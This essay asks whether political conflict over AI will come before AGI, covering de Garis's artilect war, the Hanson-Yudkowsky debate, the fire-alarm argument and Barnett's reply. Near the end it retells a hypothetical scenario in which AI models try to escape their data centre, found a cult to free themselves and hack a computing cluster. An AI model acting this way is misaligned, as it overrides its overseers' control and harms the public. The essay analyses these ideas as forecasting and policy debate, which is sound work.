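# Whether political conflict over AI will precede artificial general intelligence

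## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. People already argue over existing AI systems. Some expect AI short of AGI to disrupt enough lives, soon enough, to cause serious social and political conflict while companies are still building AGI. Others expect AI to advance so much faster than politics that AGI arrives before the public has reacted. Determining which comes first requires dating both the conflict and the arrival of AGI.

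It is hard to date either the start of political conflict over AI or the arrival of AGI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of speeches in 33 national parliaments, recounts that United States senator Bernie Sanders warned in October 2025 that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. A few months later, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium, a temporary legal halt, on new AI data centres. Even if that bill marks the start of political conflict, we would still have to decide whether AGI had already arrived by then.

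People who agree on every fact about the bill and the models could still give opposite answers, because they define AGI differently. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced the arrival of AGI in a 2023 essay, arguing that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They would have to say that AGI came before the bill. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets a much higher standard, the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57% on the paper's tests, so by that standard the bill almost certainly came first.

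Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that defining AGI has political consequences. Whoever sets the working definition also determines when people can say AGI has arrived, and therefore when some regulations and contracts take effect. In September 2026, OpenAI linked AGI's arrival to its own Astra model, a claim others deny.

### What counts as political conflict

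Political conflict over AI means organised groups pressing opposed demands about AI on those who hold public power. In *Dynamics of Contention*, McAdam, Tarrow and Tilly define a similar idea from the study of protest, which they call contentious politics. In their definition, people make claims on one another publicly, collectively and in episodes, at least one government makes or receives the claims or is otherwise a party to them, and success would affect the interests of at least one claimant. They exclude claims made entirely inside a firm or a church, as well as scheduled events such as elections, though they allow that an election can lead to contention. For AI it makes sense to include elections, since they would show whether the issue has become serious in a democracy.

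A poll in which most respondents say they distrust AI does not meet the definition, because the respondents have made no demands and have no organised opponent. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, Schattschneider (1957) estimated that a modern society holds billions of potential conflicts, of which only a few become significant. Part of his explanation is that intense conflicts displace milder ones, so a bigger, unrelated conflict that takes the public's attention threatens a new issue more than its declared opponents do. Someone can dislike AI intensely and still vote on the price of food. Political scientists call an issue's weight in such choices its salience, which a question about attitudes does not measure.

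Expert debate falls short of political conflict for a different reason. Researchers argue in public, sometimes bitterly, over whether advanced AI could escape human control, but they disagree mostly about what is true. They enter politics when they organise to ask a legislature for something and others organise to stop them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) lists three conditions that scholars attach to the politicisation of an issue: polarised positions, visibility, and resonance with the public. Experts can be polarised without the public being involved, and an issue can resonate with a worried public even when there are no opposed camps.

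Conflict also comes in grades, and nobody can test a forecast of "serious" conflict until the forecaster names one. Three are enough.

The lowest threshold is organised dispute. It is met when an identifiable group has made a public demand about AI to a public body and another organised party resists that demand. A dispute in a single city is enough, such as when a residents' association petitions the city to end police face recognition and the police object.

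Electoral conflict requires both that candidates or parties take opposed positions on AI and that votes, money or nominations shift as a result. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 parliamentary speeches from January 2023 to April 2026 and used a language model to identify those that connect AI with work. On 538 speeches that a human had also coded, the model agreed about relevance 97.8% of the time. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, roughly nine in ten from the radical left present AI as a threat to work, while liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties speak of opportunity in some 80 to 86% of theirs. But only 5,317 speeches, about one in 285, concern AI and work, and the share was still well below 1% in 2026. Parties therefore hold opposed positions on AI, at least on work, but there is little sign yet that these positions have much influence, though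 speaking time in parliament is only a rough guide to what moves voters.

The United States may be at an earlier point. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes early AI policymaking there as apparently bipartisan. The researchers surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and followed debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to find out what turns a new issue partisan. The November 2026 elections will be a harder test of that apparent bipartisanship than a survey of legislators.

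Violent conflict means that people, acting as a group or with organised support, attack other people or property, or fight one another, in pursuit of a demand about AI. A war over who may build AGI would count. The definition excludes an attack on a technology company by one person with a grievance and no organised support.

These grades measure how serious a conflict is, and a society need not pass through them in order. Saboteurs could burn down a data centre in a country where no candidate has ever mentioned AI. McAdam and colleagues draw a different distinction, between *contained* contention, in which established actors use established means, and *transgressive* contention, in which new actors appear or people adopt means that are unprecedented or forbidden. The sabotage would be transgressive, and so would a peaceful movement of people who had never before acted together.

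### Conflict about what

Political conflict over AI can concern its present effects or the decision whether to build AGI. These are separate conflicts, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the other. A household that objects to its electricity bill, a translator who has lost her clients and a tenant misidentified by a camera all want relief from something AI is doing now. A campaigner for a ban on AGI wants to stop anyone from ever building a particular kind of machine.

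A conflict over AI's present effects can count as a conflict over AI even if it follows older political divisions, just as conflicts between older camps over trade were still about trade. In *AIPolitics 19*, a 2026 blog post, Saunders restates a prediction that AI will activate familiar political divides and is unlikely to create new ones, sorting into partisan politics much as trade and immigration did. If he is right, a fight over AI and jobs may be mostly the old fight between labour and capital, which is a reason to be careful about what it proves.

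A usable test is to delete every mention of AI, and of what the AI system does, from the claimants' public case. If the demand and the reasons for it are unchanged, the dispute is about something else. Residents who say their electricity costs too much are making an old complaint. If they add that they should not have to pay more so that companies can train chatbots, AI becomes part of their case and the dispute counts as conflict over AI.

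The test is imperfect because people choose their arguments to suit their aims. Schattschneider thought that opponents can rarely agree on what the issues are, because power is involved in defining them. A group that fears AGI may talk to a planning board about water use, since the board can rule on that. A group concerned about traffic may bring up killer robots to win allies. Counting by stated reasons will therefore miss some conflicts over AI and include some disputes that are about other things. I see no way to remove this error entirely without asking the people involved.

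Parliamentary debate also suggests that the two objects are not entirely separate. Chueri and Törnberg found that 55.2% of the responses speakers proposed were investment and support for adoption, 21.8% were regulation and restriction, 20.6% were training, and 2.3% were compensation for workers displaced by technology, which political economists had expected parties to argue over. The parties are arguing over how fast AI should come in and on what terms, before its effects on work are settled. That is closer to an argument over whether to build something than a dispute about unemployment benefit would be. But it is still about AI in workplaces, and a party can want strict rules there without having a view on AGI.

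### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and AGI

A narrow system does one kind of task, sometimes very well. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of narrow AI at "Virtuoso" level. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also classes self-driving cars as narrow. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, does many kinds of task. *Recital 97*, an explanatory passage in the European Union's AI Act, says such a model displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently. It does not require the model to be as good as a person.

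Definitions of AGI differ over which person a system must match and on which tasks. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme places "Competent" AGI at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A later framework from the same company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, learning, attention and social cognition, and compares a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that beat the median person on nine faculties but had a poor memory would show a significant weakness on this framework, though it might well pass a test that covered only "most tasks". Surveys of experts have often used another standard, under which machines must be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical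 human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this standard among the common ones.

Today's models do not fit comfortably at either end of this range. They are plainly not narrow, but OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the newest amount to AGI, and the models' uneven abilities count against them on the stricter definitions. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described leading systems as "jagged", meaning strong on expert-level questions in mathematics and science but liable to fail at counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. Some of those failures may not last, but such unevenness is hard to place on a scale with only two categories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the DeepMind levels for treating generality as either narrow or general,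 and proposed five degrees of it, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

The middle ground matters because people easily confuse the claim that narrow systems will cause conflict with the claim that conflict will come before AGI. A dispute in 2019 over software that scores benefit claims would support both. The Sanders bill would halt data centres that serve general-purpose models, so it supports only the second claim, and only if the definition of AGI is strict enough to exclude those models. A fight over face recognition that broke out ten years after AGI arrived would support only the first.

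### Two hard cases

Suppose a town council refuses a permit for a data centre only because residents cannot bear the hum of its cooling fans. This is political conflict, because the residents act together in public and want something from a government. But the dispute is about noise, and they would have made the same case against an equally loud bottling plant. The refusal may still slow the building of AGI a little if the company cannot find another site, so it belongs in an account of what obstructs AI but not in a count of people who have mobilised against it.

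A dispute's classification can change while it is under way. If the company tells the council that the country needs the site to win a race for advanced AI, and a national campaign joins in to argue that nobody should be running that race, the company and the campaign are making opposing demands about AI, even though the residents' original complaint has not changed.

Suppose that warehouse workers strike over software that sets their shifts and ranks them by speed, but neither they nor their managers call it AI. The legal definition is more useful here than everyday usage. *Article 3 Definitions* in the EU's AI Act covers a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that learns from past shifts who is likely to be slow would probably qualify, but a fixed rota that a manager typed in probably would not. If the software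 qualifies, the strike passes the deletion test, because the workers would have no grievance without what the software does.

The strike is therefore a conflict over a narrow AI system, but not yet a political one. As long as the workers press only their employer, McAdam and colleagues would not count their claim as political. It becomes an organised dispute once the union asks a labour ministry to restrict such software and the employers object. Even then, it would be weak evidence of public feeling towards AI, since the strikers may not be aware of having any feelings about AI. Someone could cite the strike to argue that AI causes conflict, but would need better evidence to argue that the public is mobilising over AI.

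### Why the order matters

Political conflict over AI can affect whether and how people build AGI only if it happens before AGI exists. Later conflict can still decide who owns AGI, who may use it and who gets the gains.

Schattschneider gives a reason to think that early conflict would matter. He argues that the outcome of a fight depends heavily on who takes part, because when a third person joins a quarrel between two others, the balance changes whatever he does. People who expect to win therefore try to keep a dispute private, and people who are losing appeal to public authority. While companies and their investors decide among themselves whether to build AGI, the rest of the public is left out. Bringing the public in works only if a government has the power to act on what people want, and without that power early conflict might achieve nothing. The kind of conflict may matter as well.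 McAdam and colleagues argue, with a little hedging, that substantial short-term change comes more often from transgressive contention than from contained contention, which would make speeches by established parties less likely to bring such change than a new movement.

Whether the public's influence would improve matters is a separate question. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Early conflict pushes governments towards acting early. It could allow more time for safety work and give people a say in a decision that affects all of them. It could also produce bad rules that are hard to repeal, or favour whichever developers face the least opposition. A public that mobilises over electricity bills may get cheaper electricity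 without changing the decision about AGI.

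## Hugo de Garis's argument that conflict comes first

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born AI researcher, has argued since 1989 that people will come into conflict over whether to build machines far more intelligent than themselves. In his later writings, the opponents eventually start a war to stop the machines from being built. He calls these machines artilects, short for "artificial intellects". He calls the people who want to build them Cosmists and those who want to prevent them Terrans.

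De Garis worked on artificial brains, which he made by evolving neural networks through repeated mutation and selection. In *The Artilect War*, a draft of the book he published in 2005, de Garis (2001) described himself as a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private.

In *What If AI Succeeds?*, an early version of the argument, de Garis (1989) predicted that the main question in 21st-century politics would probably be who or what is to be the dominant species. He called for a world conference on it but did not yet claim that politics would act in time. In a companion article, *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) expected a bitter ideological conflict on a planetary and military scale, but he thought it unlikely that a world state able to enforce a ban would exist within the 20 to 50 years he was considering. Armed forces would fear that the other side was building smarter soldier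 robots, and their pressure might keep research going "until it is too late". He had not yet settled whether the conflict or artificial general intelligence would come first.

### The argument and its deadline

De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper with the same title as the book, gave the clearest short statement. With one point filled in from the 2001 draft, it comes to four premises:

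1. Companies sell products with artificial brains, such as household robots, that become noticeably smarter every year.
2. People extrapolate. They ask whether the machines will match them, then whether the machines will surpass them, and whether anyone can stop it.
3. Artilects might decide to exterminate humanity, so the stake is the survival of the species. The choice is to build them or not to build them, and nobody can split the difference.
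4. Terrans who waited until artilects existed would lose to them, so the Terrans have to strike first.

The deadline in the last premise depends on de Garis's view that artilects would be too complex to design and would have to be evolved. He thought engineers would keep whatever scored well without understanding why, so nobody could predict an artilect's behaviour without running it. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) reports his conclusion that if a running machine turned out to be unfriendly, it would already be too late. He expected Terran politicians to outlaw artilects before anyone could create one.

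A war to prevent artilects has to come before artilects, but this only settles the order if the war happens. The Terrans might have every reason to act in time and still fail because they noticed too late, could not agree, or had no power. To show that they will act in time, de Garis also needs a claim about speed.

### How fast the machines improve

In the 2001 draft, de Garis wrote that the timing of the war would depend on how quickly engineers could deliver increasingly intelligent machines. He considered some colleagues' view that a computer, once it reached human level, would redesign itself and rapidly become more intelligent. If engineers needed to understand only a few pieces of the brain to start this process, he wrote, artilects could escape human control in seconds and the debate would become "irrelevant".

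De Garis accepted that fast enough progress would defeat his argument, but he doubted that progress would be that fast in the next 50 years or so. The human brain is a jumble of parts that evolution added to older parts, and he expected neuroscientists to take many decades to work it out, one piece at a time. Each piece would go into the newest products, which would leave time for "partial disasters", in which machines were smart enough to be threatening but not smart enough to run away. He called this an assumption and said he might be wrong.

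The time the Terrans need also depends on how far the laboratories are ahead of the public, which de Garis put at a decade or more. Suppose a product alarms the public ten years after the laboratories had the same ability, and the public then needs five years to organise. The Terrans will be too late unless the laboratories take more than fifteen years to get from that ability to an artilect. Companies now tend to release models within months of training them, which helps his case by shortening the delay before the public sees a new ability, but doesn't shorten the time the public needs to organise.

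Later developments have weakened de Garis's reason for expecting slow progress. He thought that nanotechnology would mature by about 2020 to 2030, that molecule-sized robots would then map the brain, and that engineers would copy what the robots found. He was confident there would be time for a conflict because he expected AI to depend on these steps. Instead, engineers built today's language models by training them on enormous amounts of text, without mapping the brain. His conclusion could still hold if progress is slow for some other reason.

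The household robots matter less to the argument. A chatbot that answers better than last year's can prompt the same questions as a robot that cleans better, and it reaches people sooner because nobody has to manufacture it. De Garis also expected owners to notice a steadily shrinking "IQ gap", which fits current models less well. Their abilities are so uneven that a user can quickly find good evidence for both alarm and complacency.

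### From public debate to war

In the 2008 paper, the debate spreads from technical people to the general public as the products improve. Political parties form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions. The Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans regard them as Cosmists. As alarm grows into panic, people assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn robot factories. The Terrans then seize the world government that de Garis expected by mid-century and begin to exterminate their opponents. The Cosmists have been expecting this and fight back.

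These steps include all three grades of political conflict: organised dispute, electoral conflict and violent conflict. De Garis could be wrong about the war and still be right that serious conflict comes first, because political parties dividing over artilects would count as serious conflict. Real attacks and campaigns against AI developers resemble the middle of his sequence much more than its end.

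The 2001 draft adds a step that weakens the link between noticing smarter machines and doing something about them. De Garis thought people would get used to the machines. As long as the machines were useful and hurt nobody, few people besides extremists would be motivated to act, and even after some sabotage and assassinations the public would grudgingly tolerate the machines. An incident would then turn the majority against them. He suggested a household robot that poisons its owners, soldier robots out of control, or a stock market shock that puts millions out of work. On this account, the timing of mass opposition depends on an unpredictable accident, which could come early and do little damage or come when the machines are already beyond control.

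De Garis hardly changed his dates for the war, which he placed in the second half of this century, probably late in it. He expected the debate much sooner, and those dates were wrong. In the 2001 draft, he predicted that intellectuals would be arguing vigorously within the decade. De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, bet that the artilect debate would be on everyone's mind within a few years. Danaylov (2012), introducing an interview in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, reports de Garis's belief that the debate should be mainstream by 2014, with films on the subject on the way.

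The products that de Garis expected to precede the debate were also late. He imagined millions of people owning robots that talked quite well by about 2011, but chatbots of that quality reached a mass public only in late 2022. The debate's delay is therefore not good evidence that the public is slower to react than he thought.

De Garis also offered some evidence about how people would divide. At the end of his talks, he asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of human extinction. He had expected about 10% to side with the Cosmists, but the audience usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. He thought such an even division would make the conflict more bitter.

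The votes are weak evidence. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not a representative sample of the public, and these people voted just after hearing the lecturer's account of the question. He doesn't report how many people voted. Raising a hand also takes little effort, so the votes are little evidence of how much the issue matters to people. Polls of random samples are better evidence of what the public thinks, though not necessarily of how much the issue matters to them.

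De Garis did not rely on the votes consistently either. In the draft he expected most people to side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove", because fear is such a strong emotion. But a large Terran majority makes war less necessary, since a majority can pass a law.

### Why war might not follow

In the draft's longer story, the United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence after one or more incidents. Some countries refuse at first because their economies depend on the industry. De Garis's example is Japan, which would lose sales to any rival that ignored the ban. He thought every country would probably adopt Terran policies eventually.

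A ban on machine intelligence above a safe level would be a compromise. People would keep their useful robots, the industry would keep most of its market, and only committed Cosmists would lose what they care about most. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that no compromise is possible. De Garis answered that a ban may be very hard to police if someone can build an artilect in a basement. That makes the compromise fragile, but governments have lived with fragile weapons agreements for decades without going to war over each suspected breach.

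De Garis's forecast of the death toll also makes the case for a first strike look weaker. His Terrans reason that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking billions of people. If a strike killed eight million of the world's eight billion people and was certain to prevent artilects, then counting only lives, it would be justified when the chance of extermination exceeded one in a thousand. But he also predicts that the Cosmists will be armed and ready and that billions will die. If the war killed four billion, the chance of extermination would have to exceed one half, even if a Terran victory were guaranteed. A Terran who counted future generations would accept a lower threshold, but anyone who believed de Garis's forecast would still have a strong reason not to start the war.

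He reached the figure of billions by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars. At best, this estimates how deadly a major war would be, and it is no evidence that one will happen. His favourite historical comparison is the question "Who should own capital?", which split the world between capitalism and communism. That dispute was bitter and global, and both sides were heavily armed, but the two superpowers never fought the all-out war they prepared for.

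The order of events also becomes less certain later in the draft's story. The outlawed Cosmists set up a secret colony on an asteroid, and war breaks out after the Terrans discover it. By then the colonists may already have built their first artilects. De Garis offers this only as a sample scenario, but it shows that a ban on building artilects could delay the war until after they exist.

### Artilects and AGI

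Even if every premise holds, the argument places the conflict before artilects, which are far more capable than AGI. De Garis estimated that the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second, based on 10¹¹ neurons, 10⁴ connections per neuron and about 10 bits a second per connection. His figure for a hand-held artilect was 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many. Processing rate is not intelligence, as he acknowledged elsewhere, but the figures show that he meant something far beyond a machine that matches a well-educated adult at most cognitive work.

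Terrans could therefore strike years after AGI arrived and still stop artilects in time. How much this matters depends on the length of takeoff, the period of progress around and beyond human level. If takeoff lasts days, "before artilects" and "before AGI" mean nearly the same thing. If it lasts decades, the whole war could happen after AGI but before artilects. This is awkward for de Garis, because the slow progress that gives his Terrans time to organise also makes AGI more likely to arrive before they finish. Someone who accepts OpenAI's claim that the AGI era has begun could still consistently expect his war.

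His predicted sequence supports the claim that conflict comes first better than his argument for a first strike does. He predicts that parties will form while the gap between robots and people is still closing, which is before AGI on most definitions. But that is a forecast about when people will become alarmed, and the Terrans' deadline does not support it.

### Goertzel's disagreement

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who edited a journal issue on artificial brains with de Garis, also wants artilects. De Garis says they share essentially the same vision of humanity as a stepping stone to artilects but disagree about the politics. Goertzel is optimistic that artilects can arise peacefully, while de Garis expects extreme violence. In 2025 Goertzel suggested that early AGI might provide enough benefits to soften the opposition.

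De Garis had granted much of this in 2001 and expected the war anyway. He wrote that for about the next 30 years brain-like computers would be "far too useful to be suppressed", because they would clean houses, teach children, help experts make decisions and create great wealth. He was frightened of the longer term. The benefits would postpone the opposition without removing its cause, since a machine that cures diseases may still have a successor that kills everyone. They would also give companies, employment ministers and armies more to defend when the opposition came.

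That is a fair reply about the war, but it somewhat weakens his argument about timing. If benefits keep people quiet for 30 years, the Terrans have that much less time to organise before artilects arrive. Goertzel's suggestion is also limited, because the benefits of early AGI can't calm anyone until early AGI exists. They might prevent a war in the period between the arrival of AGI and that of artilects. Whether people fight before AGI depends on what they get from earlier systems and whom those systems hurt.

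## The argument that general AI arrives before the public reacts

De Garis expected people to become frightened as they watched machines improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has made two claims that would make a timely reaction less likely. In 2011 he argued that a small team could build AGI with little visible effect on the world until it succeeded, leaving the public little to react to. In 2017 he argued that no event before AGI, however visible, will convince everyone that it is near.

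### The hidden project

Yudkowsky described the hidden project in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson at Jane Street, a trading firm, transcribed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In his scenario, a programming team much like the AGI projects of the day finds some deep insights, combines them with published work and continues in private. It builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Each version is better than the last at making improvements, so the AI soon far exceeds human ability. Yudkowsky called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. When a listener asked whether the team would release anything before it finished, he joked that the basement would have no windows, implying that it would not.

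A small team can build general AI before the public reacts only if little is left to discover. Yudkowsky guessed that AGI needed about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality. One group might find ten, but a thousand would take a whole field. He also expected the finished program to think fast. He put neurons at about 200 cycles a second and a computer chip at two billion, which is ten million times as many. Even a millionfold speed-up would fit a year of thinking into about 31 seconds. The comparison is loose, because a chip may need many cycles to do the work of one neuron firing.

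Yudkowsky allowed that the first working version might be a bit slower than people at scientific research, so it could fall short of AGI on a strict definition. But he expected it to go from there to far beyond human ability in weeks or hours. That would leave De Garis's Terrans almost no time to organise between AGI and artilects, instead of the years they might otherwise have had.

### Hanson's many projects

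Hanson thought that a team working alone would fall behind everyone else. He argued that most innovation comes from many small improvements made in different places, and that teams that exchange improvements benefit from all of them. If a team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, the rivals probably have thirty that it lacks, so its overall lead is small. Secrets also leak. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley knows that departing staff will take its ideas with them, and accepts this because new staff bring ideas from other companies.

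Hanson's historical cases support the same conclusion. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world, partly because it needed trading partners and partly because others could copy it. In 2008 he had also discussed Douglas Engelbart, whose team used its own computer tools to build better ones. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart's team was the closest thing Hanson knew to a small group improving itself into dominance, but Engelbart lost most of his funding within a few years.

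Yudkowsky preferred the precedent of human evolution, in which one species acquired general intelligence and left all the others behind, even though human brains have nearly the same parts as chimpanzee brains. Hanson replied that early humans could not share what they had with other species, while AI projects can share with one another. He did concede that a project might gain a large lead at once if it were the first to copy a human brain into a computer, because an almost correct copy would be useless and a correct one would work as well as a person. He thought this relatively unlikely.

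The audience voted on whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would dominate more of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and Hanson's from 40 to 33, with the rest becoming undecided. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific.

The two men disagreed much more about secrecy than about speed. Hanson accepted that machines might make the world economy grow much faster, but he objected to the idea that one project in a basement would get all the growth. On his account, the public would be able to see the change happening but might not have enough time to respond. If fifty companies improved their models together and sold each new version, everyone could watch the progress, but a legislature that needs three years to pass a law could still act too late.

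### The smoke-filled room

The fire-alarm claim starts from a psychology experiment in Latane and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. A few minutes later, according to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, they released white smoke through a vent in the wall and watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke thickened.

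Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. The experimenters also put unsuspecting participants in the room in groups of three, and in five of the eight groups nobody reported it. If each person had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, someone would have reported it in about 98% of the groups, but someone did in only 38%.

In another version, two of the three people were actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their forms. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the psychologists' description of the ten real participants. One reported the smoke. The other nine kept filling in their questionnaires for the full six minutes, coughing, rubbing their eyes and waving the fumes away from their faces.

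Yudkowsky attributes the result to embarrassment. Nobody wants to panic over something harmless, so each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. Seeing the others look calm gives each person a reason to stay seated, even if all three are privately worried. Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But an alarm creates what philosophers and economists call common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

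Grace (2021), writing at the research group AI Impacts, notes that Latane and Darley favoured a slightly different explanation, in which people see that others are relaxed and sincerely conclude that there is no danger. An anonymous poll should reveal a lot of hidden worry if embarrassment keeps people quiet, but none if they are sincerely reassured. In the first case, a politician who speaks first may find that support already exists.

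Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public fights and arguments in three places. At least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. This is consistent with the smoke experiment, because a fight is much harder to misread than white vapour from a vent. It suggests that bystanders' paralysis depends on the danger being ambiguous, and Yudkowsky thinks the signs of AGI will always be ambiguous.

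### Why every sign is arguable

Yudkowsky's main reason is that whenever a machine does something impressive, people can conclude that the task was easier than it looked. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which mainly showed that chess does not require general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo's success at Go was better evidence of general progress, because its methods were less specialised. But he could not prove that it put AGI ten years away, and anyone could still say that Go was easy.

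Yudkowsky argues that experts cannot settle the matter because a technology feels distant until someone knows how to build it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these examples knowing how they ended, and plenty of people have called a technology distant and been right. His argument still holds, because it only requires that a technology feel equally distant whether it is near or far off.

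He also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave even odds of this happening within 44 years. Others were asked the same question about every *occupation*, and they gave even odds within 121 years. The second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a forecast that nearly triples when the question is reworded is unlikely to prompt the public to act.

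By 2017 several leading scientists had said what would convince them that AGI was close: seeing how to build it with the tools they had, no longer finding their work difficult, or finding a machine impressive in conversation in ways they could not explain. Yudkowsky answered that AGI would probably already exist by the time any of these happened, and that the only reliable warning would be a running AGI.

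Grace doubts that people need an alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing, and the participant surrounded by actors still sat there. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks being watched slows people down but doesn't stop them, and that they usually escape danger more gradually. Evidence accumulates, a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment, and the next few find it easier.

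A reader commenting on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* accepts that alarms are rare but argues that this is the problem. The reader says most dangers have no mechanism for creating common knowledge because nobody has paid to set one up. That is a fair worry about whether people will act in time. But if Grace is right about the gradual build-up, organised groups can form long before most people are convinced, and a few such groups are enough for political conflict.

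### What the claims imply for political conflict

If a hidden project succeeds, there will have been little public conflict over whether to build AGI, because almost nobody will have known that anyone was close. A few people might have campaigned on theoretical grounds, as de Garis did. Conflict over narrow systems could still have come first, since a tenant misidentified by a camera has a grievance whether or not anyone is secretly building AGI.

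The fire-alarm claim implies much less, because people can fight over AI without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Some will fight because they disagree about it. A translator who has lost her clients to AI can oppose it without a forecast. The lack of agreement does make it harder to assemble a majority for a measure that demands large sacrifices, such as a ban, because opponents can always reply that AGI is decades away. It also makes the first strike that de Garis's Terrans planned harder to time. They have to attack before artilects exist but late enough to persuade people that the threat is real, and no event will mark that moment.

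Yudkowsky wrote that a general panic might happen before AGI, though people often remember him as predicting a calm public. He thought the panic would be a coincidence, perhaps set off by a Hollywood film, that it would focus on fairly trivial dangers, and that it would not be evidence of how close AGI was. Such a panic would still be political conflict over AI if people organised and made demands of a government.

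The fire-alarm claim can be true even if the hidden-project claim is false. Companies could openly build increasingly capable models and sell them to millions of people while specialists still disagreed about whether the next one would be AGI.

### Barnett's reply

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that many stories of AI catastrophe assume what he called an inattentive humanity, in which governments and the public don't notice AI becoming steadily more dangerous, or do very little about it. He thought the assumption was clearest in stories where AI goes from obscurity to dominance almost at once. He also read Yudkowsky's two claims as parts of a single view.

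*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) provides independent evidence that people worried about AI thought this way. Grace collected the reasons she had heard for not trying to slow AI down. One was that persuading the public would be "absurdly ambitious", given how hard it was to persuade even professors of AI. Grace disagreed, and pointed out that societies had already held back other valuable technologies out of caution, including nuclear energy and human cloning.

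By the time Barnett wrote, US president Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety and Britain had held an international summit. Prominent scientists had signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, Congress had held a hearing, and an open letter had called for a pause in building larger models. All this happened while the economic effects of AI were still tiny. Barnett also thought the timing showed that people were reacting to the new language models more than to lobbying by those who had worried about AI for years.

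He gave three reasons to expect the attention to last:

- People think ahead, and they often take the advice of well-informed experts.
- AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to demonstrate how it can fail.
- Not wanting AI to kill everyone is a natural thing to care about.

From these, Barnett estimated a 60 to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulated world, for instance, or check its answers with a second model trained to detect lies. He did not expect the rules to be perfect. He was more worried that governments would regulate quickly and badly, as he thought Congress had done in 1998 with a copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks even for legitimate purposes.

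### Oil spills and forgotten incidents

Barnett took one of his examples of an inattentive humanity from an imagined history of the coming decades, published in 2022 by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn. In it, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people. One model tries to found a cult that would free it, then tries to escape from its data centre. Another, built for medicine, hacks a large computing cluster and tries to recruit people from the public for an experiment. Each incident is in the news for a few days, and then people forget it as they forgot the oil spills of the 2010s.

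Stefan Schubert, a researcher who commented on the piece, thought the comparison was wrong. An oil spill is upsetting, but people understand what happened and have no reason to expect the next spill to be far worse. A model's attempt to escape would involve a new and poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year. People would respond to what the attempt suggested about the future as well as to the damage.

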